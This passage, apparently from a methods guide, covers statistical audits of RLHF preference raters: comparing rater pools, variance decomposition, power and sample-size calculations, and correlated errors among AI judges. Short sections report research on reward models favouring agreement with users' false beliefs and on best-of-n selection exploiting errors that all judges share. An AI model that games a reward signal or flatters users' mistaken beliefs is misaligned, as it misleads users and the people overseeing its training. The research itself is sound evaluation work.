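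The same caution applies when the buyer tries to correct the raters. If the buyer tells them not to reward length, they may start to rely on headings or a confident tone as signs of effort. Nobody seems to have tested this on preference raters, but the check is simple. After any change to the instructions, the buyer can repeat the edited-pair test for length and for every cue that tends to accompany it, using responses the raters haven't seen.

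## Comparing raters who differ in background, instructions or tools

Edited pairs can expose a shared bias, but only for cues that somebody thought to edit. A buyer can also keep the responses the same and change the raters. If everyone in one pool overvalues long answers, their labels look like ordinary judgments of quality. When a second pool without that habit labels the same items, its labels differ from the first pool's, and the difference must come from the raters or their working conditions. The comparison won't reveal the bias if both pools share it, because their labels will match.

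Bharadwaj and colleagues' edited pairs can be used to compare people and reward models as two pools of raters. The pools differed widely on length, but both strongly favoured lists.

### What a gap between two pools means

Suppose pool A has the running example's length bias of 1.5 and pool B has a bias of 0.5. On edited pairs that differ only in length, pool A chooses the longer version 82% of the time and pool B 62%. The log-odds are 1.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1. What that gap means depends on how much the buyer's target values the extra length:

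| Value of the extra length under the target | Bias of pool A | Bias of pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

A buyer who wrote down the target in advance knows which row applies. Without a target, the buyer can tell that the pools of raters differ, but not which pool is right or what bias they share.

Comparing the pools on ordinary pairs also helps the buyer decide what to audit. With enough votes from each pool, both majorities pick the better response on every aligned pair. On conflict pairs, pool A's majority picks the longer, worse response and pool B's picks the better one. An auditor could therefore find all of pool A's majority errors by examining only the pairs on which the majorities differ. But if pool B's bias were 1.2, its majority would also be wrong on conflict pairs, so the majorities would agree on every pair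 and the auditor would find none of the errors this way.

### Vendors, experts and instructions

In the simplest comparison, the buyer sends the same items to two vendors, or to raters in two regions. The buyer can randomise the order of the items and responses but not who works for which vendor. The vendors' raters may differ in language, education, pay, training and supervision, and any of these could cause a gap between their ratings. Giving both vendors the same instructions and interface removes two other possible causes.

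Comparing experts with generalists has the same weakness. In SummEval, the experts' average ratings were almost unrelated to the crowdworkers'. Experts know more, but they may also spend longer on each item. To separate the effects of knowledge and time, the buyer could give some randomly chosen generalists as much time and the same reference material as the experts.

Instructions are different because the buyer can assign them at random within one pool of raters, as in the wording tests described earlier. Suppose raters told to look for "thorough" answers choose the longer edited version 82% of the time, and raters told to look for "useful" ones choose it 62% of the time. Apart from chance, the wording must have caused the difference, which is about 1 in log-odds. The preference of about 0.5 that remains under the "useful" wording comes from something both groups share, such as their background,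 the interface or the rest of the instructions, unless the extra length improves the answer by that much.

Randomising raters is better than randomising items, because a rater who has read both versions of the instructions can't forget one of them. Raters who share a chat channel may also compare notes, which would shrink the measured difference between versions. To prevent this, the buyer can assign whole teams to one version, though this requires more teams. Repeating the experiment within each vendor is also useful. If "thorough" has a large effect at one vendor and none at the other, the vendors have probably taught their raters to interpret the word differently.

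| Comparison | What the buyer can randomise | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Two vendors or regions | Order of items and responses | Recruitment, language, pay, training, supervision |
| Experts and generalists | Order of items and responses, extra time for some generalists | Knowledge, education, pay, professional habits |
| Two sets of instructions | Which raters get which set | Every difference between the two texts, if there are several |
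| People and an AI judge | Order of items and responses | Nearly everything, including what the AI learned from people |

### Splitting the variance

A buyer who suspects several causes can study them together. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, divides the variation in a set of measurements among its possible sources, called facets. Bayerl and Paul (2007), in *Identifying Sources of Disagreement*, recommended it for annotation projects. It works best with a crossed design, in which every combination of conditions occurs. If two pools label the same items under two sets of instructions, the total variance is

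σ²(items) + σ²(pools) + σ²(instructions) + σ²(items × pools) + σ²(items × instructions) + σ²(pools × instructions) + σ²(the rest).

The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. A large items × pools term, for example, means that the pools disagree about particular items. Each rater belongs to one pool and should see only one set of instructions, so raters are "nested" rather than fully crossed with the other facets, and some of their effects can't be separated. Bayerl and Paul note that with three facets, nesting can reduce the number of components from seven to five.

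They demonstrated the method on agreement percentages from an earlier study of phonetic transcription. The level of detail accounted for 34% of the variance, the type of consonant for 26%, and the transcription team for only 0.4%. They concluded that the four teams did comparable work, and that the project should simplify the task and train people on the difficult consonants. But the small team component means only that the teams had similar levels of agreement, and all four could have been making the same mistakes.

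Analysing the labels themselves avoids that problem, although the results depend on how the labels are coded. The table breaks down the variance of single labels when pools A and B judge the same ordinary pairs.

| Coding of the labels | Items | Pools | Items × pools | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First or second response | 27.5% | 0% | 3.6% | 68.9% |
| Longer or shorter response | 15.9% | 3.6% | 0.6% | 79.9% |

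If the buyer shuffles the order of the responses, both pools pick the first one half the time. The pool component is then zero, and the difference in length bias between the pools appears only in the interaction. Recoding each label to show whether the rater chose the longer or shorter response moves most of that difference into the pool component.

Either way, the pools' share of the variance looks negligible. Bayerl and Paul offer a rule of thumb that a component under 8% is small, though they say this depends on its relative importance. By that rule, a buyer would dismiss a difference that moves the longer version's win rate from 62% to 82%. The share is low because single labels are mostly noise. Over thousands of labels the noise averages out, but a pool's bias does not, so for this purpose the buyer should look at the gap between the pools rather than its share of the variance.

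The theory also explains why a single pool can look so reliable. In an example from Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992), people each write essays on three topics, and two raters mark them. If the investigator wants to know how well people write on any topic, a person's particular skill at these three topics counts as error, and the reliability coefficient is 0.74. If the investigator will only ever use these three topics, that skill counts as writing ability, and the same essays and marks give a coefficient of 0.88.

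When a buyer has only one pool, whatever that pool especially likes about a response counts as quality. In the running example, the same coefficient for an average of five labels is 0.76 in a pool with a bias of 1.5 and 0.58 in an unbiased pool. Brennan stresses that investigators must choose which raters they want to generalise to, because the theory doesn't determine this.

### Raters who judge answers to their own questions

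Who wrote the prompt may also matter. Shapira and colleagues studied prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. They call a comparison between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user a mixed pair, and define a bias statistic for each prompt:

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P)),

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. The average covers the responses that the language model would normally produce. A positive B means that raters lean towards agreement, whatever the user's position happens to be.

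B can be negative even when raters usually prefer the agreeing response. If they prefer it 60% of the time in each of nine mixed pairs but only 1% of the time in a tenth, they prefer it in 54% of comparisons overall. B is still −0.09, because the tenth pair's negative log-odds outweigh the positive log-odds of the other nine combined.

The theorems connect B to the reward model. If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly, a reward model trained on unlimited data gives agreeing responses a higher average score when B is positive, and only then. If the fit is imperfect, the gap in average score is still at least

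B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, any B above 0.22 guarantees that the reward model favours agreement. Light optimisation against that reward then makes the language model agree with false beliefs more often. Under heavy optimisation the direction can change, because a few responses with extreme scores come to dominate.

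Shapira and colleagues tested reward models rather than raters. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement with false beliefs on those prompts and reduced it on the others. This supports the link from reward to behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the raters' B was positive, since a reward model can also favour agreement because it can't identify the right answer.

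One conjecture is that raters may favour responses that agree with a user's false belief because agreement seems supportive, or because they hold the same belief. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses. Some labelling work already separates these roles. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes OpenAI contractors who read real users' prompts, summarise what they think each user wants, and then rate and critique several responses.

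To test the conjecture, a buyer could have raters write prompts about their beliefs, keep the prompts whose belief is false, and give each mixed pair to the prompt's author and a randomly chosen colleague. Suppose authors prefer the agreeing response 70% of the time and colleagues 60%. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.41, so authorship adds 0.44. The 0.41 that both groups share is also a bias if the target puts accuracy first, because the belief is false. Some colleagues will have the same misconception, and asking about their beliefs in an earlier session would show how much of the 0.41 that explains.

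### AI judges as a second pool

An AI judge is a cheap second pool of ratings, unaffected by fatigue or the vendor's rater training. It may still share the human raters' biases, since its developers probably trained it on human preferences. Using several AI judges doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used more than 350 models to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 42% of the time, against 13% expected if models chose among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, they matched 60% of the time, against 33% expected at random.

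Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture. Some of this overlap may arise without shared bias. One wrong answer is often more plausible than the others, so models may choose it independently. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will be counted as sharing an error, which would happen more often with accurate models. The questions also had right answers, so the study doesn't measure shared preferences, such as a preference for longer responses.

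*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that, because their errors were correlated, nine AI judges provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The errors also favored one label, "contradiction", which made up 51% of the wrong labels on those 51 items but was the correct label for only 16.5% of the whole set.

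Choosing judges from different model families may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

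The arithmetic explains why. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the less similar judge instead accepts 25% of false claims, with ρ still at 0.26, that share rises to 9.5%.

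Gorbett and colleagues can prove that judges share some errors without knowing the correct answers. They show each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two judges accept both statements, they have made the same error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the check can't distinguish them from two judges who are right. The equivalent check for preference labels is to swap the order of the responses, but this can't reveal a preference for longer responses.

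### Why averaging judges leaves the common error in place

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse what happens when a developer averages the scores of J judges. In the simplest version of their model, each judge's error on a response is a common part c plus an individual part u. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J.

If the judges' shared error c and each judge's independent error u both have variance 1, a single judge's score has an error variance of 2, the average of nine judges' scores has 1.11, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 1. Disagreement among the judges depends only on u, so they can agree closely even when c is large. A developer who generates many responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select responses whose scores the shared error raises most.

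They also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal the error that all the judges share. As with the bias that human raters share, adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves every score unchanged. The developer therefore needs an outside measure of quality.

If the developer subtracts a noisy outside measure of quality from every judge's score, the noise appears in every judge's apparent error and looks exactly like a mistake the judges share. This could have affected another result from Kim and colleagues, who compared 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted jobs with human ratings. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65, even for models from different companies, but any mistakes in the human ratings would have raised that figure.

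Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve the problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. They recommend measures of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge. Two similar language models would probably not qualify.

### Testing an AI judge against human raters

Before replacing raters with an AI judge, a buyer may want evidence that it is at least as good. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items:

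1. Set one person aside and count, item by item, how often the AI matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does.
2. Count how often the person matches them at least as well as the AI does.
3. Test whether the AI's rate is higher, after subtracting an allowance from the person's rate because human labels cost more. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts.
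4. Repeat for each person. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

This test compares the AI's labels with those the other people chose. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal AI under this test reproduces the majority vote, including any bias the majority has.

If three raters each have a length bias of 1.5, the test would rank an AI that always picks the longer response above one that always picks the better response. The first AI ignores quality, yet it does at least as well as the excluded rater on 97% of ordinary pairs. The second does so on 88%, and the raters beat it unless the buyer makes an allowance for cost.

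*AltRA-Test* presents a version of the test that doesn't need the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the AI's and checks whether agreement falls by more than a set margin. The test works well when most people are right. On a set of images with known labels, where people were 94% accurate, eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. In simulations where people and AI shared a bias, the test still rejected AI judges that were noisier than the people. But the case that matters here is an AI without the bias, and its disagreements with biased people would count against it.

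### When separate raters use the same AI tool

All these comparisons assume that the pools are separate. In September, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The rules forbid this, and contractors who review others' work may not use grammar or translation tools either. Mercor, a company that employs some of the contractors, said it removes anyone it catches.

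One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught", but the report rests on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it doesn't establish how common the practice is. The report also doesn't show how many preference labels came from AI, since the work includes written critiques too. Still, a vendor's contract doesn't guarantee that its labels come from people.

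A comparison between vendors can fail to reveal a shared bias when even a modest fraction of the labels is copied from an AI tool. Suppose that at each of two vendors, 30% of the labels come from the same tool, which always picks the longer edited version, and the other raters are unbiased. The longer version then wins 65% of the time at both vendors, so the gap between them is zero even though both have a bias of 0.62 in log-odds. Adding that tool as a third judge would seem to confirm the result. In the alternative annotator test, raters who secretly used the AI being tested would help it pass.

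Cox reports that reviewers check for AI use by looking for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. When raters only choose between two responses, without written comments, reviewers can check only their speed. The buyer can get better evidence by having raters repeat some of the work in similar supervised rooms, with AI tools available to a random half of them and not to the other half. Both halves should be supervised because supervision itself might change their labels.

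### When a difference is not an error

Two pools of raters may disagree because they have different preferences. Raters in one region may like a full explanation while those in another prefer a short answer, and neither group is mistaken. If the goal is to measure what a product's users prefer, a gap between regions is information about those users. Treating the gap as noise, or retraining one pool until it matches the other, would erase that information.

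Pooled tests can hide such differences. *AltRA-Test* includes an example with DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. Four AI models passed when the researchers drew human labels from the whole pool. When the researchers tested 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race separately, only one model passed in all of them, and the other three failed in the Latinx group. Failing means only that the data didn't show the AI to be an adequate substitute for human raters, and agreement among the people was already low, at an alpha of 0.20. For studies of differing views, the researchers also propose a stricter version of the test, in which an AI fails if it makes the labels much more uniform than people's.

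Whether a gap between two rater pools reflects error or values depends partly on the question. If the pools disagree about the year of a treaty, at least one is wrong. If one pool favours whichever response appears first, that is also an error, because no sensible set of values justifies it. Gaps over length, bluntness or warmth are harder to classify. The buyer can give both pools the same time, sources and interface and see whether the gap remains. If it disappears, the working conditions probably caused it. A gap that remains is more likely to reflect a real difference in preference, although it could also come from a misconception common in one region.

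In any case, the buyer should record which pool gave each label. A reward model trained on equal numbers of edited-pair labels from pools A and B would add about 0.94 for length, too little for one pool and too much for the other. If both pools' preferences are legitimate, somebody has to decide whether to train separate models, let users choose, or favour one group, and a buyer who merges the labels makes that decision without anyone noticing.

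## Choosing sample sizes and dividing the budget

A gap between two pools or a 55% win rate on edited pairs may be real or due to chance. More judgments make it easier to tell, but some designs need far more than others. To detect the length bias in the running example, a buyer needs about 17 judgments of edited pairs or about 375 answers to clear-cut gold questions. A weaker bias requires about 790 judgments of edited pairs or more than a million gold answers.

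### Significance, power and the smallest bias worth finding

*Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018), a guide for heart surgeons, explains what to settle before collecting data. The significance level is the probability that a test reports an effect when there is none, and is usually 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size when it exists, and is usually 80% or 90%. Surgeons must also decide the smallest effect worth detecting, a decision a statistician cannot make for them.

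A developer can make that choice by calculating how a given bias would affect training. With a shared length bias of 0.2, raters pick the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time. If the reward model learns this bias exactly, training with it multiplies the odds of the longer response by 1.2 when the penalty λ is 1, and by 7.4 when λ is 0.1. So a developer who plans to use a weak penalty has good reason to look for a bias of 0.2.

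*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) suggests estimating the effect from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In its example, one language model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies a full study of about 730 judgments at 90% power. But the true win rate after such a pilot could easily be from 42% to 70%. If it were 70%, the study would need only 66 judgments, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect. A pilot is useful for spotting a very large bias, but it's a poor basis for choosing the final sample size.

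### Formulas for one proportion and for two

On edited pairs, the buyer compares one proportion with a known value. If unbiased raters choose the longer version with probability p₀ and biased raters with probability p₁, the number of independent judgments needed is

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.82, n is 17. Lee uses a shorter formula that treats both square roots as 0.5, which gives 20 here. For a bias of 0.2, both formulas give about 790.

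With aligned and conflict gold questions, the buyer compares two proportions, neither known in advance. Hickey and colleagues give this formula for the number of judgments in each group:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂. The biased pool is right on 92% of aligned pairs and 38% of conflict pairs, so n is 11 per half. A common shortcut puts the second square root in both places and gives 8.

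The table applies these formulas to the running example at 5% significance and 80% power.

| Design | β = 1.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs, both versions shown together | 17 | 790 |
| Edited versions, each compared with a third response | 30 per version | 1,900 per version |
| Gold questions of ordinary difficulty, aligned against conflict | 8–11 per half | 500 per half |
| Clear-cut gold questions, aligned against conflict | 116 per half | 5,600 per half |
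| Clear-cut gold questions, overall score | 375 | 1.2 million |

Agreement statistics and repeats aren't in the table because no number of them would reveal this bias. To use the overall score on clear-cut questions, the buyer must also know that unbiased raters would get 98.2% right, and few buyers could know that so precisely. Splitting the same questions into aligned and conflict halves removes the need for a baseline and cuts the cost.

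Edited pairs require few judgments partly because the buyer knows that unbiased raters would choose each version half the time. If the buyer instead used the same pairs to compare a pool that has a bias of 0.2 with an unbiased pool, the comparison would take about 1,570 judgments from each pool. That is four times as many in total as comparing the biased pool with the known rate of one half.

Halving a small bias roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed to detect it, so a bias of 0.1 would take about 3,100 judgments of edited pairs.

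A biased pool can also pass a test that is too small to detect the bias. If the longer version wins 53 of 100 edited pairs, the result isn't significant but is compatible with a bias anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.5. Lee argues that such results should count as underpowered rather than as evidence of no bias. A buyer who wants to show that any bias is smaller than 0.3 should ask for the whole 95% confidence interval to lie between −0.3 and 0.3. With about 470 independent judgments, an unbiased pool would meet this standard 80% of the time.

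### Exact tests for small samples

These formulas approximate the true distribution of the results with a normal curve. A'Hern (2001) calls this "technically incorrect" for small clinical trials and uses exact binomial probabilities instead. With 17 edited pairs, the exact test indicates a bias towards length if raters choose the longer version at least 13 times. It would have an 82% chance of detecting the bias of 1.5.

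Adding an 18th judgment lowers the test's power to 78%, because the longer version must then win 14 times to keep false alarms below 5%. Power drops again to 74% with 19 judgments, then rises to 86% with 20, when 15 wins are enough. The manual for SAS, a statistics program, calls this the "sawtooth" phenomenon. Twenty judgments are therefore a safer choice than 17. Stata, another statistics program, has a command called *power oneproportion* that calculates the power of the exact test for a given sample size but doesn't find the size needed, so the buyer has to try several.

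The approximation is more misleading for the gold questions. With eight questions per half, Fisher's exact test, the best-known exact test for two proportions, has only 48% power to detect the bias of 1.5. It needs 13 per half to reach 80%. *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests* (2025) compares leading alternatives, including Boschloo's test, which is somewhat more powerful than Fisher's.

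### When the same raters give many judgments

The formulas also assume that the judgments are independent. If one rater judges 50 edited pairs, that rater's personal taste for long answers affects all 50. The design effect gives the resulting loss of precision:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of judgments in each group and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that lies between groups. Here each rater is a group. With ρ = 0.05 and 50 judgments per rater, the design effect is 3.45, so the 790 judgments become about 2,700, from 55 raters. If the buyer ignored this and collected only 790, the true confidence interval would be 86% wider than the reported one, because its width grows with the square root of the design effect.

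Even a ρ of 0.05 means that raters differ substantially. On edited pairs, their individual rates of choosing the longer version would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

Spreading the work over more raters reduces the total number of judgments needed. With 10 judgments per rater, the buyer needs about 1,150 judgments from 115 raters. The number of raters has to exceed nρ, which here is 790 × 0.05 = 39.5, so with fewer than 40 raters, no number of judgments would be enough. Exactly 40 raters would have to judge about 1,500 pairs each.

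Groups are rarely equal in size. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average size as an approximation, but this is too optimistic when a few raters do most of the work. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, also account for the variation in size, for which the usual formula is

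1 + ((1 + c²)m̄ − 1)ρ,

where m̄ is the average group size and c is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their average. If raters average 50 judgments but c is 1, the design effect rises from 3.45 to 5.95, and the buyer needs about 4,700 judgments.

An experiment with real labels suggests that ignoring such grouping can lead to a sample that is much too small. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) repeatedly resampled toxicity labels to count how many were needed to show that one simulated model was worse than another. The same raters had labelled all the comments in each batch of 20. Finding a difference in accuracy took 500 labels when the analysis ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept them. The researchers tried only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase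 could be anything from twofold to tenfold.

Judgments of the same pair are also related, because a clumsy edit can affect every rater who sees it. For a fixed budget, the buyer can therefore estimate the pool's average bias more precisely by collecting one judgment on each of many pairs than by collecting many judgments on each of a few. Other goals call for a different split. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that more ratings per item worked better for measures that compare average ratings or whole distributions of ratings, while more items worked better for counting which model won.

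### More raters or more pools

A group of correlated judgments can come from many people, because raters in the same office or at the same vendor share training and working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters who each make one judgment and work in groups of 200. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. Five groups can never be equivalent to more than 5 / 0.1 = 50 independent judgments, so adding a million raters to the same groups would gain only about two.

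The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured ρ among RLHF raters. Lee found that allowing for correlation within prompts made almost no difference in Chatbot Arena data. But Arena users seldom judged the same prompt, and Lee didn't group judgments by person or workplace in that check. Buyers who record each judgment's rater and office could estimate ρ from their own edited pairs.

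Whether the figure of 48 matters depends on what the buyer wants to know. If the buyer wants to know how biased these five groups are, perhaps because those groups labelled the dataset, a thousand judgments count as a thousand separate observations, except where the same person made several of them. If the buyer wants to estimate bias among raters at other vendors, the sample is effectively five groups.

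Suppose pools of raters differ in how often they choose the longer edited version, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Ten thousand independent judgments from one pool would measure that pool's rate to within one point, but the average across all pools could easily be 20 points away. Two pools are enough to discover that pools differ, but not to estimate the overall average precisely. Even with unlimited judgments from each pool, a typical 95% confidence interval for that average would be about ±90 points with two pools, ±16 with four and ±7 with ten.

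The same limit applies when the buyer tests two sets of instructions by assigning whole teams to one or the other. Hemming and colleagues describe a trial of support workers for new mothers that had 20 midwifery teams per arm. To detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, the researchers needed 385 women per arm if the women's outcomes were independent. With ρ = 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough. With ρ = 0.07, they would need at least 27 teams per arm, however many women each team enrolled. With only 20 teams per arm, the smallest rise they could detect at that ρ was about 12 points.

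In the earlier example, raters told to look for "thorough" answers chose the longer version 82% of the time, and those told to look for "useful" ones chose it 62% of the time. Independent raters would need to give 82 judgments per version of the instructions. If the buyer assigns whole teams and ρ is 0.1, each version needs at least nine teams, and with only nine, each team would have to give more than 90 judgments. With 12 teams, 20 judgments each would be enough.

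### Testing many cues

A buyer who tests 20 cues at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the raters have none of the biases and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the buyer tests each cue at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a bias of 0.2 then takes about 1,500 judgments per cue instead of 790.

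When some false alarms are tolerable, the buyer can instead limit the false discovery rate. Xu and colleagues did this to find raters with a position bias, using a method built for that purpose. For cues, the simpler Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is usually enough. The buyer ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with a limit of kq / M, where M is the number of cues and q is the highest acceptable share of false alarms. The largest p-value that falls below its limit counts as a discovery, as do all smaller ones.

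Suppose 20 cues are tested with q = 10% and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030. Their limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first four cues count as discoveries, provided none of the larger p-values falls below its own limit. A Bonferroni correction at 5% would keep only the first.

Neither method corrects for overestimating the biases it finds. With 200 judgments of edited pairs, a test at the 5% level would detect a true bias of 0.2 only about a quarter of the time. It detects a bias towards length only if the longer version wins at least 115 times, which gives an estimated bias of at least 0.30. A developer who used this estimate to correct the reward model would overcorrect.

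The buyer should test the surviving cues again with new responses and new judgments, and estimate the bias from only the new results. The buyer should also write down the cues, tests and thresholds before collecting anything, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk require for their proposed audit. Otherwise, it is easy to try several definitions of "longer" and keep the one that works.

### How large an audit should be

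Dataset creators seldom justify the size of their quality checks. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that only 18% of the publications with human annotation reported an error rate. The median check covered 200 items, and none of the publications gave a statistical reason for its sample size. The median error rate was 6%. An auditor who finds that rate in 200 labels, or 12 errors, can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 3% and 10%.

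Evaluations of language systems have had a similar problem. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the most common design at a leading 2019 conference used three workers and 100 items, enough to reliably detect only large differences.

A buyer who only needs to decide whether to accept a batch can save money by using acceptance sampling instead of estimating the error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) borrow this method from manufacturing and find that it needs up to 50% fewer inspections than confidence intervals with similar guarantees. The buyer sets an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and the risk of a wrong decision in each case, and a program calculates how many labels to inspect and how many errors to allow. In a two-stage version, the inspector checks a small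 sample and takes a second one only if the first is inconclusive.

In the running example, an inspector could check 200 labels and reject the batch if more than 64 were wrong. This rule would reject the biased pool's work about 78% of the time and the unbiased pool's about 5%. But the buyer could choose 64 only by knowing that unbiased raters are wrong on 27% of these pairs. On harder pairs, the same rule would reject unbiased raters' work too. Acceptance sampling is therefore better at catching a temporary drop in label quality than at finding a bias that raters share.

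An AI judge can reduce the number of expert reviews needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which an AI judge rates every item and people rate only a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the AI predicts them poorly. In an audit for shared bias, those people must be the experts, because an AI that shares ordinary raters' bias would look reliable when compared with them.

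### What each check can find

No single check covers every kind of error, so the budget must be split among several. In the table, "partly" means that a check works only for some biases or only with many judgments per rater.

| Check | Random error | One rater's bias | Differences between pools | Bias shared by all raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement statistics | Yes | Yes, if the others lack it | Yes, if compared within and between pools | No |
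| Repeated comparisons | Yes | No, if it is steady | No | No |
| Counting wins for the first position | No | Position bias only | Position bias only | Position bias only |
| Clear-cut gold questions | Careless work | Partly | Barely | Barely |
| Ordinary gold questions, split by cue | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the answer key lacks it |
| Models that infer accuracy from labels | Yes | Yes, relative to the others | Relative differences only | No |
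| Edited pairs | No | Partly | Yes, for the edited cue | Yes, for the edited cue |
| Second pool | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert audit | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, if the experts lack it |

### A plan for 50,000 comparisons

The plan below is an untested illustration, not an established standard. A vendor's 200 raters each label 250 comparisons, with one label per comparison. The buyer suspects five cues, considers 0.3 (a 57% win rate on edited pairs) the smallest bias worth finding, and assumes ρ is 0.05 within raters. The raters label 20,000 comparisons first, and the buyer releases the other 30,000 only after steps 2 to 5.

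| Step | Check | Judgments | Result that triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear-cut gold questions, 16 per rater, throughout | 3,200 | Fewer than 13 right: stop the rater and relabel their comparisons |
| 1 | Repeats, 5 per rater, throughout | 1,000 | Self-agreement falls by over 6 points between the two halves of the job: look for fatigue or confusion |
| 2 | Edited pairs, 600 for each of five cues | 3,000 | The version with the cue wins over 55.5%: go to step 3 |
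| 3 | Fresh edited pairs, 400 for each of up to two cues | 800 | It wins over 55% again: write new instructions and retest |
| 4 | Second pool relabels part of the first batch | 2,000 | One pool chose the response with the cue in over 55% of disagreements: experts examine 100 of them |
| 5 | Expert audit of 500 random pairs, plus the 100 from step 4 | 600 | Accuracy on aligned and conflict pairs differs by over 8 points: relabel the first batch |

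This adds up to 10,000 rater judgments, a fifth as many as the dataset contains, and up to 600 expert judgments. The 16 gold questions per rater follow the square-root rule. Five repeats per rater are too few to judge one person, but the thousand repeats across all raters are enough to track the pool as a whole. Counting how often the response shown first wins needs no extra judgments.

Edited pairs come early because they are the cheapest way to find a shared bias, and because writing new instructions costs much less than collecting new labels. The 55.5% threshold corresponds to a 1% significance level, which is 5% after a Bonferroni correction for five cues. All the thresholds assume that an unbiased rater would have no preference between the two versions.

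The second pool comes before the audit because its disagreements with the first pool can help the experts choose which labels to check. About 39% of its labels, or 780, should differ from the first pool's. If the two pools have the same length bias, each should have chosen the longer response equally often in those disagreements. An uneven split alone doesn't justify relabelling. The random audit has to stay separate from the 100 disagreements the experts review, or the estimated error rate will be too high.

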